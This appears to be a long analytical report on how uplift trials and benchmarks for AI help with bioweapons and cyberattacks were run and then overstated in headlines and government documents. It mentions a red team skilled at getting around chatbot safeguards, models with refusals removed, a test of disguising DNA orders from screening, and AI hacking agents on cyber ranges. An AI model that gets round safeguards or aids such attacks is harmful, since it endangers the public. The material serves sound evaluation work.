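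The three extra teams show why the main comparison was so imprecise. Scores varied so much between teams that a modest effect of the chatbot would be hard to see. Two of the extra teams had little experience with biology or chatbots, and their plans scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards and scored 5.24, the highest of all 15, although its plan didn't go through the full review that had lowered the other scores. Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature. They concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot.

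Safeguards also affected the result. One chatbot refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. The study therefore tested what these teams could get out of two chatbots with safeguards. Yet the report's first key finding is that planning a biological attack lies beyond the models' "capability frontier". The results don't establish this claim about capability, because a model that refuses to help may still be able to. Mouton and colleagues are more careful in the report's conclusion, where they write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

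The two organisations had similar statistical results but described them differently. OpenAI, whose estimate was above zero, wrote of a mild uplift, while RAND, whose estimate was slightly below zero, wrote of no significant difference. OpenAI suggested reasons for the contrast, including its larger sample and its use of a version of GPT-4 without refusals. It also said RAND had concluded that language models don't increase access to information, but RAND had scored attack plans rather than access to information.

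### How the results became headlines

OpenAI had already gone beyond the experiment in its online summary, where it wrote that GPT-4 provides at most a mild uplift in "biological threat creation accuracy". That phrase sounds as though somebody had tried to create a threat, and for this reason Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought OpenAI might have overstated its result. Bloomberg's *OpenAI says GPT-4 poses little risk of helping create bioweapons* quotes a more careful version, in which GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift in information acquisition for biological threat creation".

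"At most" is also a problem, because it sets an upper limit that the data don't support. Suppose the experts' gain of 0.88 points had a standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, of 0.5 (an invented figure). The 95% confidence interval would then extend to about 1.9 points. To say "at most mild", OpenAI would have needed to show that even a gain that large was mild. It had no standard for judging this, and wrote that it was uncertain how meaningful the observed increases were.

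Many journalists then reported a risk or a prediction instead of an uplift. Bloomberg opened by saying that GPT-4 poses "at most" a slight risk, which applied OpenAI's qualifier to a claim OpenAI hadn't made. The headline of Anders (2024), *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says*, kept the idea of a small increase. Business Insider's *ChatGPT probably won't help create biological weapons, OpenAI says* (2024) and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Probably Won't Make a Bioweapon* gave forecasts instead. Quartz reported that GPT-4 "doesn't pose a risk", but later quoted OpenAI's view that the model may help experts find information.

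Some reports also got the facts wrong. Bloomberg and Gizmodo both implied that everyone with GPT-4 had the version without refusals, when only the experts did. Gizmodo reported the gain of 0.88 points as an 8.8% increase in accuracy, which would be right only if the internet group had averaged 10 out of 10. If that group had averaged, say, 4, the increase would have been 22%. VentureBeat reported a slight improvement in accuracy only for the students, who gained less than the experts.

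The footnote led one news report to overstate the result. The blog post *OpenAI says there's only a small chance ChatGPT will help create bioweapons* quotes the report as saying that GPT-4 gave all participants a "statistically significant" advantage in total accuracy. OpenAI had said only that the difference would have been significant under a different analysis.

*GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the scores correctly and mentions that they weren't significant. But its headline says the study found GPT-4 "no more risky than online search", and the article calls this a welcome antidote to the claims of "AI alarmists". This mistakes "not significant" for "no effect". The article also presents a result about written answers as one about risk, and recommends it to regulators as a guide.

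The wording of RAND's result changed in a similar way, and much of the change came from RAND itself. RAND's abstract states that the models "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack, wording that at least hints at the limits of the measurement. According to DailyAI, RAND titled its announcement "Current Artificial Intelligence Does Not Meaningfully Increase Risk of a Biological Weapons Attack". RAND's newsletter for policy readers, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), made the strongest claim, that existing models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". DailyAI then told its readers that ChatGPT wouldn't tell them anything they couldn't already Google, although RAND hadn't disclosed which chatbots it had tested.

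Similar statements appeared in government documents. Peppin and colleagues quote the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which concluded in January 2024 that language models "do not significantly increase the risk" of somebody creating a bioweapon. "Significantly" could mean "by much" or refer to a statistical test. In July 2024, NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, stated in the *Public Safety* chapter of a report that no current models "offer uplift" over the internet. That statement also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, which neither of the January studies had tested. Earlier in the chapter, NTIA had stated more accurately, citing RAND's study, that the difference between these models and other sources remained unclear.

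None of the best-known phrases passes the four-part test for restatements set out earlier.

| Source | Wording | What was tested? | Against what? | Conditions? | Unknowns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "at most a mild uplift in biological threat creation accuracy" | Unclear | No | No | In the next sentence |
| Bloomberg, quoting OpenAI | "at most a mild uplift in information acquisition" | Yes | No | No | In the next sentence |
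| Business Insider | "probably won't help create biological weapons" | No | No | No | No |
| *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* | "no more risky than online search" | No | Yes | No | No |
| RAND's newsletter | "do not increase the operational risk" | No | No | No | No |
| NTIA | no current models "offer uplift" over the internet | No | Yes | No | No |

A headline has little room, so it's fairer to judge a news story as a whole. The Decoder's *OpenAI explores how good GPT-4 is at creating bioweapons* has an alarming title, but the article is fair. It gives the scores and the comparison with the internet. It also says that only the experts had the version without refusals, that the differences weren't significant, that GPT-4 had no tools and that nobody tested practical work.

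### Whether the reassurance was right anyway

The reassuring headlines might have been correct even if the studies didn't prove them. OpenAI found that step-by-step methods for making biological threats were already easy to find online, yet bioterrorism has been rare. It inferred that the real obstacles are more likely to be laboratory access and expertise in fields such as virology. In November 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made the same point about RAND's earlier work, asking whether somebody with a chatbot's instructions would know how to do the hard lab work.

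Peppin and colleagues developed this into a fuller argument about the steps that come after finding information. They cited estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. They found no study that connected better information from a chatbot to success in the later steps, and concluded that the models then available didn't meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet.

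This is a good reason to expect that a gain of 0.88 points on a written task added little to the risk in early 2024. But it rests on what is known about laboratories and past attacks, and an official who hears that "a study found" no added risk will think it rests on the study's results. Peppin and colleagues themselves blur the distinction between test results and risk when they write that all the studies with an internet comparison found "a non-significant increase in risk". None of the studies measured risk, RAND's estimate was a decrease, and Peppin and colleagues' own table lists the statistical significance of the third study, by Anthropic, as unclear.

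If this argument is right and laboratory skill is the main obstacle, the written tests in the two studies can't measure whether a model helps people overcome it. A low uplift score on those tests would then be only mildly reassuring.

Researchers have also challenged the idea that laboratory skill is such a barrier. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly gain only by doing the work. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One case in chemistry is weak evidence about biology, but it shows that a determined person can sometimes overcome a practical barrier. RAND published this paper too, and its title is nearly the reverse of RAND's January 2024 announcement. Both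 can be right, because the earlier study tested two chatbots from summer 2023 and the later paper is about much newer models. An official who had read only the 2024 headline would not have known that it applied only to those two chatbots.

### A sentence that would have passed

OpenAI could have summarised its study like this:

In a randomised study, 50 biologists and 50 students answered written questions about making biological threats. Those with GPT-4 and the internet scored slightly higher than those with only the internet, by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists, whose version of GPT-4 didn't refuse, and 0.25 among the students. The study was too small to rule out either no benefit or a considerably larger one, and it didn't test laboratory work.

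For RAND, this would have been enough:

Eight teams had chatbots from summer 2023, with safeguards in place, and four teams had only the internet. The two groups wrote attack plans that scored about the same, but the study could have missed a difference of up to about one point on a nine-point scale.

Both are longer than "at most a mild uplift", but a minister could read either in well under a minute. A headline writer with room for a dozen words could have used "Small study can't settle whether GPT-4 helps people research bioweapons".

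## What uplift trials have shown since 2025

Uplift trials remained rare after the small studies of January 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI developers, reports a trial by only one of them, Anthropic. The results of trials published since 2025 vary with the task. Access to a model tends to greatly improve people's written plans and answers to questions, but the best evidence shows a much smaller benefit, or none distinguishable from chance, when novices do the laboratory work themselves.

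### Planning on paper with Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet. Others also had Opus 4 or the less capable Claude Sonnet 4, with safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a list of the key steps.

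The internet group scored 25% on average (± 13), the Sonnet 4 group 42% (± 11) and the Opus 4 group 63% (± 13). Anthropic reported an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. All participants, with or without a model, made what Anthropic calls critical failures.

Anthropic had judged beforehand that an uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 times or more would add significant risk. It considered 2.53 too close to 2.8 and released Opus 4 with extra safeguards as a precaution. The caution was reasonable because the ratio is imprecise. If the ± figures are 95% margins of error, its interval runs from about 1.4 to 4.4.

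Later accounts were vaguer. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that people with Claude 4 models got "much higher scores" and made substantially fewer critical failures, and calls written trials "imperfect proxies" for real situations. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* (*Time*, May 2025) reports the company's chief scientist as saying that Opus 4 performed at a "significantly greater" level than Google search and earlier models. The article describes the trials as measuring help for a novice "attempting to create a bioweapon", but doesn't mention that participants only wrote plans or that all of them made critical failures.

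### "2.5 times" or 38 points

In the Opus 4 trial, people with the model scored 2.5 times as high as people without it, a difference of 38 percentage points. The ratio sounds more dramatic but doesn't show the starting point. A score that rose from 2% to 5% would also be 2.5 times as high, but only 3 points higher.

Ratios are also sensitive to small changes in the comparison group's score. If the internet group had scored 20% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been 3.15 times, above Anthropic's 2.8. If it had scored 30%, the uplift would have been 2.1 times. In either case, the absolute gain would have changed by only five percentage points. The internet group's score also limits how high the ratio can go. At 25%, even perfect plans would have produced a ratio of 4, so this trial couldn't have reached the 5 that Anthropic associated with significant risk.

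The absolute change is usually more useful for estimating risk, because expected harm depends on how much the chance of success rises. But a score on Deloitte's scale isn't a chance of success, since a plan that scores 63% still fails if it contains a fatal error. Anthropic acknowledged that it wasn't sure how uplift on an evaluation translates into real-world uplift.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

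Anthropic had also run a laboratory trial with eight participants in 2024. It showed no sign of uplift, but Anthropic concluded little from this because the tasks were basic and everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. Anthropic then helped fund a much larger trial by Active Site, a research non-profit.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report that trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and lacked the filters that normally block dangerous questions. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025 and worked without human guidance. The staff who assessed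 their samples didn't know who had used a model.

Participants attempted five tasks using low-risk materials. Three of them (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) represented the core of the work needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many participants completed all three.

Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher success rate.

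The individual tasks looked better for the models. According to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the group with models had higher success rates on four of the five:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
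| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The difference for growing cells came close, and it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Hong and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they write in their discussion that access to models "did improve" performance on that task.

They also combined the five tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing that few people had finished. They estimated that language models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is the best single estimate of the benefit, but the interval includes the possibility of no benefit.

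Before the results came out, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of novices would succeed with models and 12% without them. They clearly overestimated how many would succeed, since only nine of the 153 participants did. The 15-point difference they predicted is also well outside the trial's interval, which runs from roughly 10 points worse with models to 7 points better. But the predicted ratio of 2.25 is inside the trial's interval for the ratio, so the trial can't settle whether they were wrong about the relative advantage.

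### Why paper and bench point different ways

In an earlier written trial, people who used Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as those without it. In the laboratory trial, participants who could use Opus 4 and other leading models were no more likely to finish the core tasks than those without them. The two trials aren't directly comparable because their participants and tasks differed, but newer written trials also show large gains.

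*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports a trial by the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). UK AISI's virus-protocol trial also found a large advantage for participants with language models.

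One reason for the gap is how researchers score the work. A written plan can earn most of the marks despite a mistake that would make the laboratory procedure fail. For example, in a trial that Anthropic published in April 2026, biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus, and graders checked each protocol for 18 errors that would each guarantee failure. The 12 people with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, and the 10 with the older Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. But the best protocol contained two fatal errors, and Anthropic stressed that even a perfect one would be hard to carry out.

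Novices may also use the models poorly. Zhang found that models working alone often did better than novices with models, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have been useful. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Hong and colleagues suggest that some techniques are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

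However, the models seemed most helpful for growing cells, which depends on careful handling. They did badly on assembling DNA, where participants needed them to analyse sequences and choose the right materials, and they often got these wrong. The results therefore don't simply show that models can supply knowledge but not manual skill. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations for SecureBio and RAND and found that the models had frequently given incorrect advice, so a lack of practical skill wasn't the only obstacle.

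A written trial can support a claim that a model helps people plan or solve problems. The laboratory trial supports a claim about carrying out separate procedures in a well-equipped room. Its participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, so even a large benefit wouldn't have shown that a novice could make a virus independently.

The press has sometimes merged evidence from written protocols with evidence from laboratory work. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that models make non-experts "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol, and that AISI had tested this in a real laboratory. But AISI's figure of 4.7 is an odds ratio, not a ratio of success rates, and AISI tested selected AI-generated protocols in the laboratory to check whether its scoring system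 was sound.

AISI did mention separate laboratory studies, in which novices with a language model "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. That doesn't establish uplift without a success rate for people who had only the internet. More motivated participants may have used the model more and been more likely to succeed anyway. In the Active Site trial, heavier use didn't reliably predict success at growing cells.

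### One result as reassurance and as warning

People have drawn different conclusions from the Active Site result. In a post for METR (2026), one of the trial's researchers wrote that the risk at the time looked lower than most experts had inferred from test scores, and that several people had lowered their estimates somewhat. Others took the result as a warning. Rodriguez and colleagues compared the advice models gave in mid-2025 with that of 2026 models and found that it had become more accurate, including on the choice of DNA fragments, where many participants had gone wrong. If bad advice held the novices back, a repeat of the trial with newer models might turn out differently.

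In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, SecureBio's Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) warn against relying on people's lack of laboratory experience as protection. The trial partly supports their view, since more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be difficult. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, which gives some support to the opposing view.

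The numbers rule out some of these readings and leave others open.

| Reading | What the trial supports |
|---|---|
| Mid-2025 models made novices several times as likely to finish the core tasks | Unlikely, since the interval ends at 2.62 |
| Mid-2025 models gave novices no help | Not established, since the interval includes a doubling |
| Mid-2025 models held novices back | Not established, since the difference was one person |
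| Mid-2025 models helped novices get further through the tasks | Probably, though the benefit was modest |
| Current models give novices no help | Nothing, since nobody tested them |

Active Site's summary, that there is "some confidence" the effect wasn't large, is fair if "large" means a tripling. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, also describes the result accurately. It gives the number of participants, dates the models to mid-2025, and reports both the lack of a significant improvement and the modest gains along the way.

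Even a clearly positive result would need to be translated into an estimate of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Results about last year's models

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. According to METR, four new leading models came out while the trial was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the last few weeks, so the language models in this trial were mostly those of early summer 2025.

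Hacking trials have the same problem. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run at RAND for UK AISI with 157 participants, half of whom had AI tools. Most differences in how often the two groups completed a whole attack were not statistically significant. On the easiest of the three attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience. Half of the participants with AI ran into refusals, so the trial tested models with at least some safeguards in place.

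RAND carried out that work between September 2025 and January 2026, with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and published it in late May. By then Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, whose hacking ability it considered a leap. Anthropic's trials also date quickly. Anthropic published the results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, and by 9 June it had issued the *System Card* (2026) for two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. A sentence such as "trials show that AI gives novices little practical help" therefore needs to include the names of the models and the date of the work, or readers will assume that it describes whatever they can use today.

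Running trials faster would help only to a limited extent. According to METR's post, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, while companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The post proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies can run on every model. If a trial then found serious uplift, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released, unless the model's weights were public.

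## "Outperforms human experts": what the comparison shows

Because uplift trials are slow and expensive, most results still come from tests that a model takes by itself. Evaluators often compare the model's score with a human baseline, and if the model scores higher, people report that it "outperforms human experts". Whether it does, and by how much, depends on which people took the test and under what conditions.

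### How evaluators make a human baseline

Evaluators first decide who counts as an expert. For its biology and chemistry questions, UK AISI used people with relevant PhDs "or equivalent professionals", such as someone with four years' experience in biosecurity policy. That person may know a lot about regulating laboratories but little about why cell cultures die.

*TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems plan research experiments, used a more demanding human baseline. It recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to the tasks and paid them to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field first. The experts had the same time limit, computing power and coding assistant as the AI systems, but couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results. At least two experts attempted each task and the better attempt became the baseline, so a model that beats it has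 outperformed a well-prepared specialist.

People and models should also work under the same conditions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving both the same instructions, response format and tools. It also recommends testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, which makes sense for comparing AI with people in general but would set far too low a baseline for virology.

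The choice of summary figure matters too. Suppose ten virologists score 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 28, 40 and 60% on a test, and only the top three work on the viruses in the questions. A model scores 45%. (All these numbers are invented.) Each of the following headlines would be accurate:

| Human mark | Score | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all ten | 25% | AI scores nearly twice as high as virologists |
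| Number of virologists beaten | 9 of 10 | AI beats 90% of virologists |
| Average of the three specialists | 43% | AI about level with specialists |
| Best individual | 60% | Top virologist beats AI |

Evaluators also choose whether to report the model's average score or its best. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a test of disguising DNA orders from security screening, on which Beam averaged 27.9% per attempt but 51.6% when the evaluators kept only the best of three attempts.

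### The Virology Capabilities Test

Many claims that AI outperforms virologists come from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC released in April 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark*, it has 322 questions that combine text and images. PhD-level virologists wrote and checked them, and the researchers wanted questions that nobody could answer just by searching the web. A typical question describes a virus, the cells it is growing in, the conditions and what has gone wrong, and the test-taker has to identify the most likely cause.

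Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their self-declared areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, according to Chow's *Time* article *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*. All but one of the leading models beat the virologists' average. o3 also outscored 94% of the virologists on the questions that matched their expertise.

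The 94% figure shows that the low average wasn't caused by a few very weak participants. But its precision depends on how many virologists took part, which neither Chow nor the newsletter reports. If 50 took part (an invented figure), 94% would be 47 of them, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 99%. Each virologist also answered only some of the questions, so luck affected the individual scores.

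There is a good case for taking the result seriously. The questions cover practical problems that specialists find hard, and the virologists had the advantage of being tested in their own areas. SecureBio's Seth Donoughe told Chow that past attempts to make biological weapons often failed because the people involved lacked access to the right expertise. A model that can troubleshoot at expert level might give anyone some of that expertise. The researchers argued that this ability should itself count as highly "dual-use", meaning useful for both good and harm. That is a reasonable argument for precautions, and xAI added safeguards to its models in response to the test.

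One objection is that the scoring magnifies Beam's lead. In the version of the test released in July 2026, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it selects exactly the right ones. On the questions without images, experts scored 21.1% and Beam scored 52%, about 2.5 times as much. If every question had five statements, and experts and Beam judged each statement independently, those scores would correspond to judging about 73% and 88% of the statements correctly. Beam would still be ahead by 15 percentage points, but its score would be only about 1.2 times the experts'. Strict scoring can still be justified because one wrong step can ruin an experiment.

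The choice of questions also tends to lower the human score. Problems that a web search can't answer and most specialists get wrong aren't representative of a virologist's usual work. A virologist in a laboratory can also look at the cells again, run a quick check or ask a colleague. Beam's developers add that the test excludes explicitly hazardous material and doesn't measure laboratory work or how much a model improves a user's performance.

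The headlines left out most of this. *Time*'s headline said AI outsmarted experts "in the lab", although the test consists of questions and answers. Chow gave both scores and described the questions well, but presented the study as an analysis of models' "ability to actually conduct virology lab work". eWeek reported that AI had outperformed virologists in "specialized laboratory tasks". The headline of an incident database entry, OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025), doesn't mention a test, though the AI-generated summary below it correctly refers to "lab troubleshooting tests". A headline such as "AI beats virologists on written lab problems" would have been short and accurate.

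### "Far surpassed PhD-level expertise"

UK AISI's blog post *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with the institute's experts (38% in biology, 48% in chemistry) under the heading "AI models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in chemistry and biology". The text below the heading makes that claim only for biology and describes chemistry as "fast catching up". It adds that knowledge alone is "far from sufficient" to match the laboratory support a PhD researcher can give. A reader who sees only the heading will miss both of these important qualifications.

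In the full report, AISI wrote that models exceeded the expert baseline by up to 60%. This figure is relative to the baseline, which was 38% in biology, so it means a biology score of about 61% (1.6 × 38), not 98% (38 + 60). The same score would be 27% above the chemistry baseline.

AISI also reported that models were up to 90% better than experts "at providing troubleshooting support for wet lab experiments". That figure comes from a set of written questions, and language models graded the answers. Experts had scored 44% on the biology questions, so a score almost 90% higher is a little over 80%. This is a strong result, but the test didn't measure whether the models could help someone carry out an actual experiment.

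A model first beat the experts on these written questions in mid-2024. No model did so on questions with photographs, such as images of bacterial colonies in a dish, until mid-2025. The photograph questions are closer to what a novice in a laboratory would ask. During that year, whether models had surpassed "PhD-level expertise" in troubleshooting depended on the test.

The blog post doesn't report how many experts took part, how long they had or what they could look up. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for AI developers' reports on chemical and biological evaluations, covers most of these details. It says developers should state the number of people in the baseline, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. They should also report any differences between the human test and the AI test, and justify using a summary figure other than the average. If there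 is no human baseline, they should explain why.

Like AISI, some AI developers leave out details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports from three developers with the standard and finds that they included many of the recommended details inconsistently and a few not at all. AISI reasonably withholds information about its most sensitive tests to prevent misuse, but knowing the number of experts would hardly help an attacker.

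### The top 5% of hackers

Claims about hacking often compare AI with everyone who entered a competition. In March 2025, the AI research group Palisade Research and the training company Hack The Box held a capture-the-flag contest for humans and AI agents, with 20 challenges over 48 hours. Petrov and Volkov (2025) reported in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that the best AI team finished in the top 5%.

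That team's agent, CAI, solved 19 challenges and came 20th. Of the 403 registered teams, 245 didn't solve a single challenge, and CAI was in the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) highlighted a third measure of the same performance, CAI's sixth place overall during the first three hours, after which its developers paused it.

The organisers had also chosen challenges that suited AI. All the challenges involved code-breaking or reverse engineering (working out how a program functions), and could be solved without connecting to another machine. The organisers aimed for a difficulty at which one of their own agents would solve about half. A week later, CAI entered a larger contest with a more varied set of 62 challenges. It solved 20 and finished 859th of 8,129 registered teams, which is roughly the top 10%, or the top 21% of teams that solved anything.

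One of Palisade's own agents fell much further, from solving 19 of 20 challenges to solving 5 of 62. Petrov and Volkov explained that they hadn't designed its software to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required.

The agents worked without human help during the first contest, but people had prepared them. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on its software. Another entrant spent only 17 hours on an agent that also solved 19 challenges, so a high score didn't require a large engineering effort.

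The human competitors ranged from casual players to professionals, and many competed in groups. Petrov and Volkov wrote that the best AI in the second contest "outperforms 90% humans", but the contest ranked teams, which had 18,369 players in total. A percentile also depends heavily on who enters. Bengio and colleagues describe an AI system that finished in the top 3% of a high-school-level contest but solved nothing in a professional one.

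### Better at the test, better at the job, or a replacement

"AI outperforms human experts" can mean that a model scored higher on a particular test, that it is better at the experts' job, or that a novice could use it in place of an expert. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) supports the first claim for the virologists who took it.

To show that a model is better at the job than human experts, evaluators would need a fair sample of the problems that come up in it, including easy ones and ones that nobody has noticed yet. The experts would work as they normally do, with their colleagues and equipment, and the evaluators would judge the results by whether the experiment succeeded or the attack worked.

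The third claim requires a trial in which some novices have a model and others have a human expert to advise them. The uplift trials described earlier can't settle it, because they compare a model with the internet. But they give reasons to doubt it, since novices often did worse with the models than the models did alone, and the models sometimes gave them bad advice.

Anthropic reported similar problems in September 2026 in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1. The model scored 58% on the VCT, compared with 22.1% for the virologists. But the specialists who tested it found that it guessed at some quantities, made scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and reassured users about real obstacles until challenged. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. No expert rated its help as equal to that of a world-leading specialist.

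An exercise in the same system card supports the opposite conclusion. Five PhD biologists, each working with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This suggests that a model can make up for much of a biologist's lack of specialist knowledge. The evidence is weak because there were only five teams, and it doesn't show what someone without a PhD could do.

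Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 couldn't replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. As a precaution, it treated the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training with known weapons. A high VCT score is compatible with both judgements. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, encouraged the company to run larger evaluations with human participants and to work with third parties on independent risk assessments.

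### Once every model passes

By late 2026, beating the experts no longer distinguished leading models from each other. In November, Beam's developers published results for 13 models on four SecureBio tests. Anyone can download Beam's weights.

| Test | Human mark | Beam | Best of 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, questions without images | 21.1% (experts' score) | 52% | 56.4% |
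| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 33% (above the experts' median) | 48.5% | 59.3% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 31% (above the experts' median) | 61% | 61% |
| World-Class Biology | 14% (above the experts' average) | 37.9% | 47.9% |

On the pathogen test, even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3%, so "outperforms human experts" would have been true of all of them. An official could not have used that claim to decide which models needed the most attention.

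Small differences between scores aren't very informative either. When Anthropic updated its software for running the VCT, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. Anthropic didn't consider these changes meaningful.

The comparison still has some uses. A model that scores well above virologists probably has the knowledge that the test covers, so its developer can't cite the model's ignorance of virology as a reason to expect little harm. If a developer had removed virology from a model's training data, a low score would suggest that the removal had worked, as long as testers made sure that the model wasn't refusing to answer.

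A stronger human baseline would make the comparison more informative. Evaluators could use the best specialist's answer to each question, as *TasteVal* did with its tasks, or give a small team of virologists a full day and a library. They could also examine the questions that models still get wrong. Mythos 5.1 missed 42% of the VCT, and it matters a great deal to a novice relying on its advice whether those wrong answers look different from the right ones.

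## From hacking exercises to claims about real cyberattacks

Researchers who test hacking can get much closer to a real attack than those who test biology, who have to stop well short of making a weapon. They can let a model attack a simulated company network or look for flaws in software that people use every day, and they can learn from the victims of real attacks. But people describe very different achievements in much the same words. A model that "can hack" may have solved a puzzle, taken over a simulated network that nobody was defending, or broken into a real company.

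| Evidence | What a success shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag task | The model has a particular skill | Combining skills and recovering from mistakes over a long attack |
| Range without defenders | The model can chain many steps on one network | Anyone who might notice the attack and stop it |
| Range with defenders | The model can succeed while somebody, or some program, responds | The variety of real networks and of the people who run them |
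| Real software | The model can find or exploit flaws in products that people use | The protections around the product, and the rest of the attack |
| Observed attacks | Somebody used AI against a real victim | Failed and unreported attempts, and what the attacker would have done without AI |

The table is ordered roughly from least to most realistic, but no row covers everything in the rows above it. For example, exploiting a flaw in a real product may be only one step of an attack, while a cyber range can include dozens of steps.

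An official who sees only high scores on short hacking tasks can miss large differences between models on longer ones. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, compares GPT-6 Astra with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On short tasks that simulate attacks on networks, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. On Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest cyber range, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

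One likely reason is that small failure rates add up over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and a model has the same independent chance of completing each. At 96.3% per step, it would finish the attack 30% of the time, and at 98.4% it would finish 60% of the time. Models can often retry a step, so real runs don't follow this formula exactly, but a range can still reveal a difference in reliability that barely shows up on short tasks.

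### Mythos Preview and The Last Ones

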